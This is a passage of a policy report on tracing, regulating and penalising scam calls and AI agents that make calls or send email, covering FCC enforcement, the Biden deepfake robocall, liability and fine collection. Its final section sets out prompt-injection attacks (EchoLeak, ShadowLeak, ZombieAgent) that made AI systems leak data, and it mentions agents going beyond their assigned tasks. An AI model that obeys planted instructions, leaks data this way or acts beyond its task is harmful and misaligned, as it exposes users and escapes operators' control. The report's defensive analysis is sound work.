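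Other cases have moved faster. The FCC sent Belthrough a notice in September 2025, after traces identified it as the source of some suspect calls and the gateway for others. Belthrough acknowledged the notice but did nothing else, and by March 2026 the FCC had cut it off. Six months is still a long time compared with the life of a scam number. The process is slow partly to be fair to companies, which get a notice and two chances to fix the problem before losing their whole business.

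Some evidence suggests that cutting off the source works. Rupy describes a campaign that made more than five billion car warranty calls in three months of 2021. After the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters and told all US phone companies to act, the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours. However, Rupy helped to develop the ITG, and this was a single enormous campaign with one recognisable pitch. The FCC would have no such target if thousands of small operators used agents that word each call differently.

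Removal would also harm a platform's honest customers. If the FCC removed an issuing platform for ignoring traces of one customer's calls, every other business on the platform, such as a dentist's office, would lose outgoing calls two days later. That gives a large platform a strong reason to answer traces, but it also makes the FCC likely to hesitate before removing one with thousands of customers.

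### Companies that return under new names

The FCC removed more than 1,400 companies between January 2025 and November 2026, Keith reports. A removed company can't file again unless two of the agency's bureaus agree. But that bar applies to the company, and forming another takes little time or money. Bercu says callers who are caught abandon one shell company and "reappear under a new name". Some have impersonated real phone companies with similar web domains.

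Nobody seems to have counted how many removed companies come back. The ITG's traces identified an average of 30 or more new companies each month in 2025, which is consistent with a steady supply of replacements. Some of the new companies, though, are probably honest ones whose customers misbehaved for the first time.

According to the FCC's order of August 2026, three of the companies that ignored traces, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, filed on the same day in April 2024 and received consecutive registration numbers. This doesn't prove that one person controlled all three, but a person or a simple program could have noticed the pattern on the day of filing, well before the first ignored trace.

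In July 2026 the FCC proposed changes meant to catch such cases and deter bad actors from "entering or remaining in the database" (FCC, 2026). They cover vetting companies before they enter the register, the filing duties of related companies, audits, and ways to keep removed companies out. Vetting at entry seems the most valuable part, because a new company can currently send calls until traces expose it. The register held more than 11,000 filings in July, so checking each one carefully would take a lot of staff time. The agency could start with new filings that share an address, a contact or a filing date with a removed company. The FCC appears not to have adopted the changes by early December.

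### Knowing the company upstream

Phone companies could also act before the FCC does. They must already take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies that send them calls aren't using them to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic". This duty requires little of them when an agent makes only a few well-aimed scam calls a day, because the volume is low.

The FCC's proposal of May 2026 would require each company to check that its upstream provider complies with the FCC's rules and that the provider's details match its entry in the register. A company would also have to refuse or end service if the provider is, or is likely to be, the source of illegal calls. Because "likely" would be enough, a carrier could act on a run of bad traces without waiting a year for an order.

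Carriers earn money from the traffic they would have to refuse, so the rule needs its own enforcement. But a carrier that feared punishment might drop a small issuing platform after two traces, even if the platform had answered both within the hour and closed the accounts. A fair test would be based on how the platform responded and how many traces it drew relative to its call volume. Carriers should also contact a new provider through details they have found independently, since an impostor can use a look-alike domain to confirm its own claims.

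### Tracing an email

Each server that handles an email adds a line to its headers, the technical section that most mail programs hide. The recipient's mail host records the internet address of the server that connected to it, and the sender can't forge that line, though earlier lines may be false. A valid DKIM signature also identifies a domain that took responsibility for the message. For an agent's email, these clues usually lead to the inbox company in one step, while a phone trace needs about five.

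After that step, nobody is required to help trace the operator. By convention, a domain accepts complaints at an address that begins with "abuse@", but no general US rule requires an answer or sets a deadline for reading them. Some mail hosts, including Yahoo, forward users' spam reports to the sender's mail company in a standard format, so that the company can find the customer. Gmail mostly gives senders overall complaint rates, so a sender running a thousand agents can tell that something is wrong but not which agent caused it.

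Blocklists cut off email senders much as removal from the register cuts off phone companies. Private organisations such as Spamhaus publish lists of internet addresses and domains that send spam, and mail hosts use them to reject messages. These organisations can list a sender within hours and without a hearing. However, listing a shared domain because of one agent can block every agent on it, and the honest operators then depend on the list's owner to correct a mistake. The spammer can move to another domain the same day.

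If a phone or email provider won't identify a customer, someone needs legal process to compel it. US investigators can use a subpoena to obtain basic account records, such as a name, address, means of payment and login times. They can also tell the provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew that request. A private person can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena, but this costs far more than the harm from most unwanted emails would justify. These methods produce only the records the provider has kept, which may be just another email address if an agent signed itself up for the inbox.

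### When one account holds thousands of agents

A phone trace ends at a customer account. For a robocaller that was usually enough, because the customer had chosen the recording and the list of numbers. Suppose a software firm runs booking agents for 2,000 dental practices through a single account with an issuing platform. A patient complains that an agent called and asked for her insurance number, which no booking agent should need. The trace leads to the software firm's account, but the agent could belong to any of the 2,000 practices, and the practice it was working for may not have caused the call. Someone at the practice may have rewritten the agent's instructions, the firm may have changed a template that all its agents share, an intruder may have used a stolen password, or the agent may have gone beyond its task, as AI Village's agents did.

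If the platform can't tell these apart, it must either close the account, which cuts off 2,000 practices, or send the firm a warning that may not work. The easiest remedy is to give each operator its own phone numbers and never let two operators share one at the same time, so that the number and time of a call identify the practice. This needs no new technology and costs a few dollars a month per number. It doesn't help when someone else has spoofed the number, but the platform's call records will then show that it never handled the call.

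### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

Several researchers have proposed giving the agents themselves identities. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the instance could use its identifier to look up information about the system, including whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare this to aircraft, which have individual registrations as well as model names. They think identifiers are most warranted where an AI can have large effects, including where it contacts real people.

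After a crash, investigators need to identify the individual aircraft, not just its model. Similarly, the AI model's name on the email to Rob Pike did not identify the operator. Agents are harder to identify than aircraft because an aircraft keeps the same body for decades, while an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and tools in a minute and create another thousand agents in an hour. An identifier is therefore useful for tracing only if it leads to a dated record of the agent's configuration at the time.

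South, Marro and colleagues address authority as well as identity in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the person has delegated a task to the agent, with limits on what it may do and for how long. A website can check all three before it lets the agent act. If the dentist's delegation token covered only bookings, a website could refuse the agent's request to change a patient's insurance.

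This works well between computers, but a patient who answers the phone has no software to check a token, and a fraudster's agent won't present one. Signed delegation is more promising as evidence kept by the platform. If the practice had signed a token only for booking calls, the platform could show afterwards that the insurance question was outside its scope. The token wouldn't show who caused the agent to ask, since even with a valid permission to make calls, the question could have come from a bad instruction, a stolen login or the agent's own mistake.

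*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman et al., 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, addresses the same problem by treating an agent as a kind of running software and applying existing identity standards to it, without inventing a new protocol. That is sensible because companies already use these standards and know how to revoke a credential. But the draft is a non-binding proposal of a kind anyone can submit, and it mainly covers software making requests to other software.

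The simplest way to link calls to these schemes is to put a permanent code in the "origid" field of the caller ID signature. A carrier could assign one to each operator and each agent, and the platform could match it to its own records. The code should mean nothing to outsiders, because if a personal assistant had a public identifier that stayed the same across calls, businesses could use it to track the assistant's user.

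A public registry of every agent would add little to this. It would fill with short-lived entries that owners had no reason to correct, and the phone companies' register shows how hard it is to keep even 11,000 filings accurate. A register of operators would be much smaller, and US business texting already has one of roughly this kind. The platform could keep a list of each operator's agents and share it with investigators who have the legal right to see it.

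### Records an issuing platform needs

All of these schemes depend on what the platform writes down at the time. AI Village's published logs were enough for Simon Willison to reconstruct the email to Pike. A commercial platform can't publish its customers' logs, but it could keep records that would let an investigator do the same:

| Record | What it can settle | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
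| Verified identity of the operator and of any reseller in between | Who deployed the agent | Four years after the customer leaves |
| Start and end of each assignment of a number or inbox | Who held it at the time of the call | Four years after the assignment ends |
| Both numbers or addresses, exact time, call or message identifier, and the company on the other side | Whether the contact passed through the platform, and which agent was involved | Four years |
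| Agent identifier, model, permissions and each version of the instructions, with the login that made each change | Whether the operator, the reseller or an intruder changed the agent's task | Four years |
| What set off each contact: a person's command, a schedule, an incoming message or the agent's own plan | Whether anyone ordered it | Four years |
| Opt-outs, complaints and the platform's response | Whether the operator and the platform knew of a problem | Four years |
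| Recording or transcript | What the agent said and heard | 90 days, or until a complaint is resolved |

No current rule requires this whole list. The four-year period follows the one the FCC has proposed for customer identity records. Platforms should keep transcripts for less time because a dental practice's calls contain health details, and a thief who broke into the platform could read all of them. Ninety days is ample for a trace request that arrives three weeks after the call, provided that the platform preserves the transcript as soon as it receives the request.

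The record of what triggered each contact is the least familiar and perhaps the most useful. If an incoming email told the agent to ask patients for insurance numbers, the log would show the email arriving just before the agent's behaviour changed. Agents don't reliably explain their own actions, so the platform should record the sequence of inputs and tool use rather than ask the agent for its reasons afterwards.

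A platform should be able to search its records by number and time and find the operator's name within minutes, including at weekends. Some phone companies already answer traces automatically, so a software company has little excuse for missing a 24-hour deadline. Resellers should accept the same deadline in their contracts, because otherwise the platform may only be able to name a reseller that never replies.

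Some operators have no issuing platform. If the dentist ran Nous Research's Hermes agent on an office computer with a number from Twilio, Twilio's records would show the calls and the account holder. The instructions and the agent's history would be on the office computer, where the dentist could delete them. Investigators could still identify the dentist if Twilio had checked the account holder's identity, but they would need the dentist's cooperation or a court order to find out why the agent made the call.

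## Deciding who is liable and collecting penalties

After investigators identify who was involved in a call, courts and regulators must decide what each party owes, and someone has to collect it. The fake Biden call of 2024 tested both steps. It was a recording and could not converse as an agent does, but it passed through the same kind of chain of parties that an agent's call would.

### The New Hampshire robocall

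On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice like President Biden's urged them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs what he did from emails, texts and an interview.

Kramer wrote the script, including Biden's catchphrase "malarkey", and emailed it on the Saturday morning to a New Orleans magician he knew. A little over an hour later, the magician sent back two versions of the audio, made with ElevenLabs' voice software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then gave the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a time to place the calls to Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company. He told the company to display the phone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former state Democratic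 chair who was campaigning for voters to write in Biden's name. He had found her number in election filings. Voice Broadcasting suggested ending the message by telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls.

Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls using equipment from an affiliate, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of them onto the public network, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). Lingo gave spoofed calls an A attestation without verifying that anyone in the chain had a right to use Sullivan's number.

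Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Sullivan took calls from confused strangers on Sunday evening and reported the matter to the state attorney general the next morning. The Industry Traceback Group traced the calls to Lingo, which named Life. By 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life had told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had made them for Kramer. The false number deceived voters but did not hide Kramer from investigators, because each company knew who its customer was. The public learned his name on 23 February, after the magician spoke to NBC News.

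### How the cases ended

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It started with $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls that its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It acted under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA, the law on artificial-voice calls. Because the case depended on the spoofed number, the FCC would have needed a different charge if Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number and displayed it honestly.

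The FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo for the wrong attestations. Fortune (2024) reported that Lingo said it had followed the rules and had no part in producing the calls. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* reports that, among other terms, Lingo may give a call an A attestation only when Lingo itself supplied the number to the caller.

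A state jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 criminal charges in June 2025. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer admitted organising the calls, which he called his "one good deed this year" and said were meant to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. They added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate.

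The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. They dropped the claims against Lingo by agreement in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a consent judgment, a settlement that the court approved on 29 May, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). Kramer never appeared in the case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each voter: $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under two state election laws, all tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. His criminal acquittal made no difference because civil claims require less proof.

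That November, Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation, The Center Square reported. Kramer said he would not pay the resulting $22,500 or the FCC's $6 million fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Kramer, who planned the calls, refused to pay anything, while Lingo, a phone company that had not known the content of the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Unlike Kramer, Lingo had a business that depended on the FCC's goodwill. Neither the FCC, in its two cases, nor the plaintiffs in the civil suit sought money from the magician or ElevenLabs.

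### The operator

The TCPA makes a person liable for "making" or "initiating" an unlawful call, so everyone in the chain has a reason to blame someone else. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, callers want the platform to count as the initiator, while platforms want to look like mere conduits. In one example, a company gave a voicemail platform the numbers to contact and the day and time, then argued that the platform alone was responsible, which the commentator called "a real long shot".

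An operator can be liable for its own acts or for those of someone working for it, as a federal court in Arizona noted in *Soale v. eXp Realty* (2026). The FCC has said since 2013 that a seller may be liable for the calls of a telemarketer it controls, one it lets appear to act on its behalf, or one whose conduct it later approves. The magistrate judge held Kramer responsible on this basis for calls by Voice Broadcasting and Life, though he dialled none of them himself. Kramer had defaulted, so nobody argued against holding him liable.

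In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury held the satellite television company liable for about 51,000 calls by one of its dealers. A federal appeals court upheld the $61 million award in 2019, even though Dish's contract described the dealer as independent. A dental practice that hires a software firm to run its booking agent therefore can't count on a similar clause to protect it.

The federal statute on commercial email covers a business that pays or induces someone else to send its messages, but an ordinary recipient can't sue under it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), other public authorities and internet access providers enforce it. Rob Pike would have had no claim over the thank-you message he received, both because he was an ordinary recipient and because the message wasn't commercial.

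### The issuing platform

Under a test the FCC set out in 2015, a company that supplies the means of calling counts as having initiated a call if it took the steps needed to place the call, or was so involved that it should be treated as having initiated it. A platform is more likely to be liable if it knowingly lets customers break the law or helps them spoof numbers.

The FCC applied the test to two phone apps. Glide sent invitations to a user's contacts without the user choosing the recipients or the words, so the FCC treated Glide as the sender. TextMe users picked the recipients and pressed a button, so the FCC treated them as the senders.

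An issuing platform that connects a call the practice ordered resembles TextMe. A platform is much more like Glide if its software decides which patients to call and when, and its model composes every sentence. Most agent platforms probably fall in between, with the operator supplying a goal and a list and the platform's model doing the rest. Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading, but the test is sensible because it places responsibility on whoever made the choices.

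McAuliffe's March 2025 order shows how little direct involvement a plaintiff may need to allege. Voice Broadcasting and Life said they had not initiated the calls. Even assuming this was true, McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims, because companies that knew of an illegal scheme and helped it could be liable. The suggested closing line counted against Voice Broadcasting, which could hardly have noticed that the message lacked an opt-out without knowing what the message said. The companies settled before the allegations could be tested at trial.

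If liability begins only when an employee knows of the abuse, a platform has an incentive not to look for it. A platform such as AgentPhone stores a transcript of every call, but perhaps no employee reads it. Courts could remove the incentive not to look by treating a run of complaints, or an alert from the platform's own software, as sufficient notice.

### Phone companies

The originating provider mainly risks FCC penalties for failing to know its customers or attest calls correctly. Lingo's settlement was based on the attestation duty. Intermediate carriers face less risk from private suits because they normally just relay calls, but that protection weakens once someone warns them about fraudulent calls. In a Florida case that McAuliffe cited, the state attorney general alleged that Smartbiz Telecom kept connecting fraudulent calls for profit despite receiving about 250 notices about them.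 The court let the case proceed.

Such a standard works against carriers with a large and obvious problem, but low-volume fraud may never produce enough notices to put an intermediate carrier at fault. In such cases, the platform and the originating provider are the more realistic defendants.

### The model developer

A company that only supplies the model or the synthetic voice is the hardest to hold liable. It sells a general tool, may never see the phone number and usually has no contact with the person called. A victim could sue for negligence or over a defective product, but would have to trace the loss to a particular failure by the developer. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, property damage and lost data, so they won't compensate someone who only receives an unwanted call or sends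 money to a scammer.

A developer's liability becomes more plausible as it learns more about how customers use its product. A voice company that sees a customer cloning a president's voice two days before an election has a specific warning that the maker of a text model may lack. A developer that also runs the calling service, as Meta does with Muse, should face the same liability questions as any other platform.

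### What the people called can claim

A plaintiff can recover $500 under the TCPA for each unlawful artificial-voice call, and a court may triple that if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully. The plaintiff doesn't need to show a financial loss. All three New Hampshire voters recognised the Biden call as fake and voted.

Suppose the dental practice's agent calls 3,000 patients about teeth whitening without their written consent. Patients who sued as a group and won could claim 3,000 × $500 = $1.5 million, or up to $4.5 million if the practice knew it was breaking the rule. That risk deters a business with premises and insurance much more than the remote chance of an FCC investigation does, but a fraudster with a false name and no assets can ignore it.

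Damages counted per call can also add up to absurd totals. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million unlawful calls, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022, an appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether an award that large was unconstitutional. An agent can make thousands of calls from one mistaken instruction, so more small businesses could face awards out of proportion to the annoyance they caused.

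### The Federal Trade Commission's reach

The FTC can pursue companies that never place a call. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking certain parts of the rule. This could apply to an issuing platform, a seller of phone lists or a voice software company. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

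The wording about avoiding knowledge solves part of the transcript problem, because a platform that turned off its monitoring after a string of complaints would have trouble claiming it didn't know. But the rule covers only telemarketing, so it would not have applied to Kramer's calls, which sold nothing. The FTC also has no general power over common carriers, such as traditional phone companies, though it has brought cases against internet-based phone companies.

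In February 2024 the FTC proposed a wider rule against supplying goods or services to impersonators. It would have covered suppliers with "reason to know" of the fraud, potentially including AI companies. The FTC appears not to have adopted it. A reason-to-know standard would suit agent platforms well, as long as it required specific warnings, not just the general knowledge that criminals can misuse AI.

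### When the agent acts without instructions

Existing law gives little support to an operator who argues that it told the agent to fill Thursday's cancellations and that the agent decided by itself to call strangers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

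An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee abandons the job to pursue private ends. The law doesn't treat a program as having private ends, so it isn't obvious that this defense helps the operator of an AI agent. Against a claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the operator's better argument is that it didn't "make" a call it neither chose nor foresaw. An operator that gave the agent a phone line, a goal and permission to choose whom to call would have difficulty with that argument. The argument would be stronger if the operator had restricted the agent to a patient list and an intruder had removed the restriction.

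The operator's state of mind still affects the penalty. The basic $500 doesn't require proof that the operator meant to break the law, but tripling it requires knowing or wilful conduct. A spoofing fine requires intent to defraud or harm. If an agent displayed a false number without being told to, the FCC would struggle to prove that intent unless the operator knew about it and let it continue.

Negligence depends on whether the operator took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. AI Village's December emails would be harder to defend on that test than its autumn ones. Reasonable precautions might include a fixed contact list, a sending cap or human approval before the agent first messages a stranger. However, a claimant must usually prove real damage, so negligence law is more useful to a patient whose records leak than to one who gets an annoying call.

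The best-known ruling on the defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The case was a small claim about statements on a company's own website, and it does not bind US courts, but its reasoning applies readily to an AI agent on the company's phone line.

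Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability. Utah law likewise doesn't let a business defend itself against consumer protection claims by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

No US court appears to have decided a TCPA case about an AI agent that chose whom to contact. Such a case would be hardest if the agent had also opened its own account, because the plaintiff would first have to establish who the agent was acting for.

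### Fines imposed and fines collected

In 2019 Sarah Krouse reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the FCC had ordered robocallers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790, or about $33 for every $1 million. The FTC had collected $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it since 2004. These figures are old, and some of the FCC's orders were too recent for collection to have finished, but later cases give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

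In August 2023, the FCC issued its largest robocall fine, $299,997,000, against a network of companies, including Sumco Panama, behind the car-warranty calls of 2021. The FCC doesn't appear to have announced any payment. Two of the people it held responsible, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, were already under court orders banning them from telemarketing, so there was little reason to expect another order to make them comply.

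Even a solvent, identifiable offender can avoid paying a penalty for years. In 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million for thousands of racist robocalls. He didn't pay, and the Justice Department had to sue him, according to Law360's *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller*. The government later won a judgment for the full amount, but to collect on a judgment it still has to find assets. A 2024 settlement with the FTC imposed a $10 million penalty on XCast Labs, an internet phone company accused of carrying illegal robocalls after repeated warnings, but suspended the penalty because XCast couldn't pay.

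FCC fines are large because the agency calculates them per call, so a cheap calling campaign can produce a fine far greater than everything its organiser owns. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to what an offender will actually lose. A smaller sum taken in advance may deter more. A platform could hold a deposit from each new operator and keep it if the operator broke the rules. Wireless carriers already do something similar with business texts. T-Mobile charges messaging companies up to $2,000 for a serious violation, and those companies pass the charge on to the sender. A private charge is quick to collect, but a wrongly accused sender needs a way to appeal.

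### *FCC v. AT&T*

Collecting penalties may become harder. In 2024 the FCC fined four mobile carriers over their handling of customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T. The carriers paid, then argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fraud penalties through in-house proceedings.

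On 4 June 2026 the Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the reasoning. The securities regulator could collect its penalties itself, for instance by garnishing wages. The FCC can't collect anything, so its order doesn't finally determine what anyone owes and doesn't need a jury. After receiving a forfeiture order, a company has two options:

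- It can pay and appeal. The appeals court sits without a jury and largely defers to the FCC on the facts.
- It can refuse and wait. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the case from the beginning before a jury if the company wants one.

Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The Court also settled a dispute among lower courts by confirming that defendants can contest both the facts and the FCC's view of the law at trial. Some courts had allowed a fresh trial of the facts only and accepted the FCC's view of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026).

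Kramer therefore had no legal duty to pay the FCC when he refused. The Justice Department has until September 2029 to sue him. He is legally required to pay the three voters $22,500 because a court has already entered judgment against him.

Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) emphasises that the FCC now depends on the Justice Department to turn an order into an enforceable judgment. The Congressional Research Service expects more companies to refuse to pay, and notes that the department may decline cases because of weak evidence, limited staff or other priorities. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the FCC keeps considerable leverage because its investigations are slow and expensive and many companies would rather settle.

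Both predictions can be right, for different defendants. Fraudsters who never paid penalties still won't pay, and a large carrier will often settle to protect its reputation. The decision should matter most to mid-sized phone companies and issuing platforms, which can afford a lawyer and may expect the government not to sue over a few million dollars.

The FCC has up to four years to bring a spoofing case, and the Justice Department has five more after the final order to sue for the penalty, so a jury might hear about a call nine years after it was made. A platform that deleted its logs after four years might be unable to show that it had acted properly. Once an investigation begins, the platform should keep all relevant records until the case ends.

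### The proposed $2,500 per call

In its April 2026 proposal on customer identity checks, the FCC suggested a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call that a provider let through by failing to do those checks. The agency's earlier proposed fine against Telnyx, nearly $4.5 million for about 1,800 calls, works out to roughly the same rate. The proposal also describes an alternative of one fine per unchecked customer, regardless of how many calls that customer made.

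Penalties charged per call give providers a good reason to limit new accounts. At $2,500 per call, a provider risks $25,000 if an unverified operator can make ten calls and $4.5 million if the operator can make 1,800. The provider would want to know much more about the customer before lifting the limit.

A fine based on the number of calls reflects harm poorly when an agent picks its targets. A careless provider could be fined $2,500 for one call in the cloned voice of a distressed sister that costs a family its savings, but $7.5 million for the dental practice's 3,000 whitening calls, even though no patient lost money. A fixed minimum fine for each customer the provider failed to check, plus a smaller charge per call, would suit agents better. The FCC could add to the fine where victims had lost money, since its guidelines already let it increase fines for substantial harm.

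### Voxbeam

The FCC's case against Voxbeam, a wholesale phone company in Florida, shows how a per-call fine works. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) alleges that between 31 March and 2 April 2025 Voxbeam accepted 60,873 calls from Axfone, a Czech phone company. Many displayed the numbers of Bank of America, Chase and other US institutions. Axfone had never filed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so Voxbeam should have refused its calls.

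Axfone had been a Voxbeam customer since 2012 but had sent no calls since November 2018. Voxbeam admitted that it hadn't checked the register when the account became active again. It blocked Axfone less than a day after the first traceback request and says it now watches for dormant accounts that resume calling. An earlier trace, in August 2024, had also led to Axfone, which gave its customer's name as "Tyler Perry".

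FCC staff verified 2,250 of the calls. At $2,500 each, the fine came to $5,625,000, which the agency cut by 20% for Voxbeam's quick response, leaving $4.5 million. That is about $74 for each of the 60,873 calls. The number of calls staff verify therefore affects the fine far more than the discount does. The FCC says sampling is a practical necessity and still produces a fine large enough to deter, but sampling gives companies little way to predict what they will owe.

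Voxbeam's breach is otherwise well suited to a fine. The rule was clear, looking up one name would have taken a minute, and the government could prove the case to a jury with a register and some call records, without showing that Voxbeam knew about the fraud. In Telnyx's case, by contrast, a jury would have to decide how thorough an identity check should have been. A 20% discount seems small for a company that stopped the calls within a day, because providers should get a bigger reward for answering a trace quickly. The fine is still a proposal, and the FCC appears not to have issued a final order by early December.

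### What robocall volume and complaints show

Penalties do not appear to deter robocallers strongly. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.5 billion in 2025, even though the FCC issued its record fine and removed over a thousand companies from the network during that period. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls did fall, from about 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 2 million in 2024. Reported fraud losses rose to $12.5 billion in 2024, including $2.95 billion from impostor scams, according to FTC figures that the FCC cites in the Voxbeam notice.

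None of these series measures deterrence. YouMail's total is an estimate that includes lawful reminders from pharmacies and schools, so illegal calls could fall while the total stays level. Complaints may fall because phones block more calls, scammers have moved to texting, or people have given up on reporting calls. The loss figures include fraud that began online. Nobody knows how many calls there would have been without enforcement.

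The car-warranty calls dropped suddenly in July 2022, when the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying them. The agency didn't propose the $300 million fine until that December and didn't impose it until the following August, so the fine didn't cause the drop.

Robocall counts will also become less informative as agents spread, because calls that an agent words differently each time may not be counted as robocalls. The Industry Traceback Group could better test whether penalties work by comparing how often its traces led to Lingo before and after the 2024 settlement, then making the same comparison for similar companies that the FCC never fined.

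## Protecting agents from the people who call and write to them

Elm Street Dental publishes its booking agent's phone number and email address so that patients can reach it, but a thief can use them just as easily. Strangers choose what the agent reads and hears, and the agent can look up appointments and send messages. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system with private data, exposure to strangers' content and a way to send information out, and a booking agent can hardly do its job without all three.

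A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this problem with older attacks on databases, which programmers can block by restricting the form of the input. They can't restrict email in the same way, because a message to a dentist can take any form. Sublime Security, which sells partial solutions, writes in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that no complete technical solution exists yet.

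### Stealing private data

The best-documented attack on an AI that reads email is EchoLeak. Researchers at Aim Security developed it in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral describe how it worked:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message contained instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's injection filter missed them.
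2. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal files.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program loaded the image automatically. This sent the address, with the text inside it, to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the program trusted.

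The employee clicked nothing and saw at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is known only as a successful test. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). An attack using an earlier Copilot flaw, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, also began with a malicious email but needed the user to click a link. Microsoft took from February to July 2024 to fix that flaw.

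EchoLeak needed the image trick because Copilot couldn't send email by itself. The dentist's agent can, so an attacker would only have to get it to reply.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a similar test on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches websites and, with the user's permission, a Gmail inbox. Radware planted an email with instructions that a person wouldn't notice. When the user asked for a report on the day's messages, the agent found an employee's name and address in another email and sent them to the attacker's server. ChatGPT's safeguards blocked Radware's early attempts, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't have spotted the leak on its own network.

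Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* also reported the fix. Nobody has identified a victim.

Within weeks, Radware found a way around OpenAI's new protection, which stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. The new attack, ZombieAgent, supplied ready-made addresses that could spell out the data one character at a time, as eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December 2025, according to SecurityWeek. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that ChatGPT then stopped opening links from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index.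 These fixes blocked particular routes for leaking data but didn't stop the model from following a stranger's instructions. The booking agent's main route for leaking data is its own outgoing email, which has to stay open.

A thief on the phone may not need prompt injection. The caller can claim to be a patient and ask when "my" appointment is. People have long fallen for this kind of deception. In 2006, investigators working for Hewlett-Packard posed as directors and journalists to get their records from phone companies, and Congress soon made the practice a federal crime.

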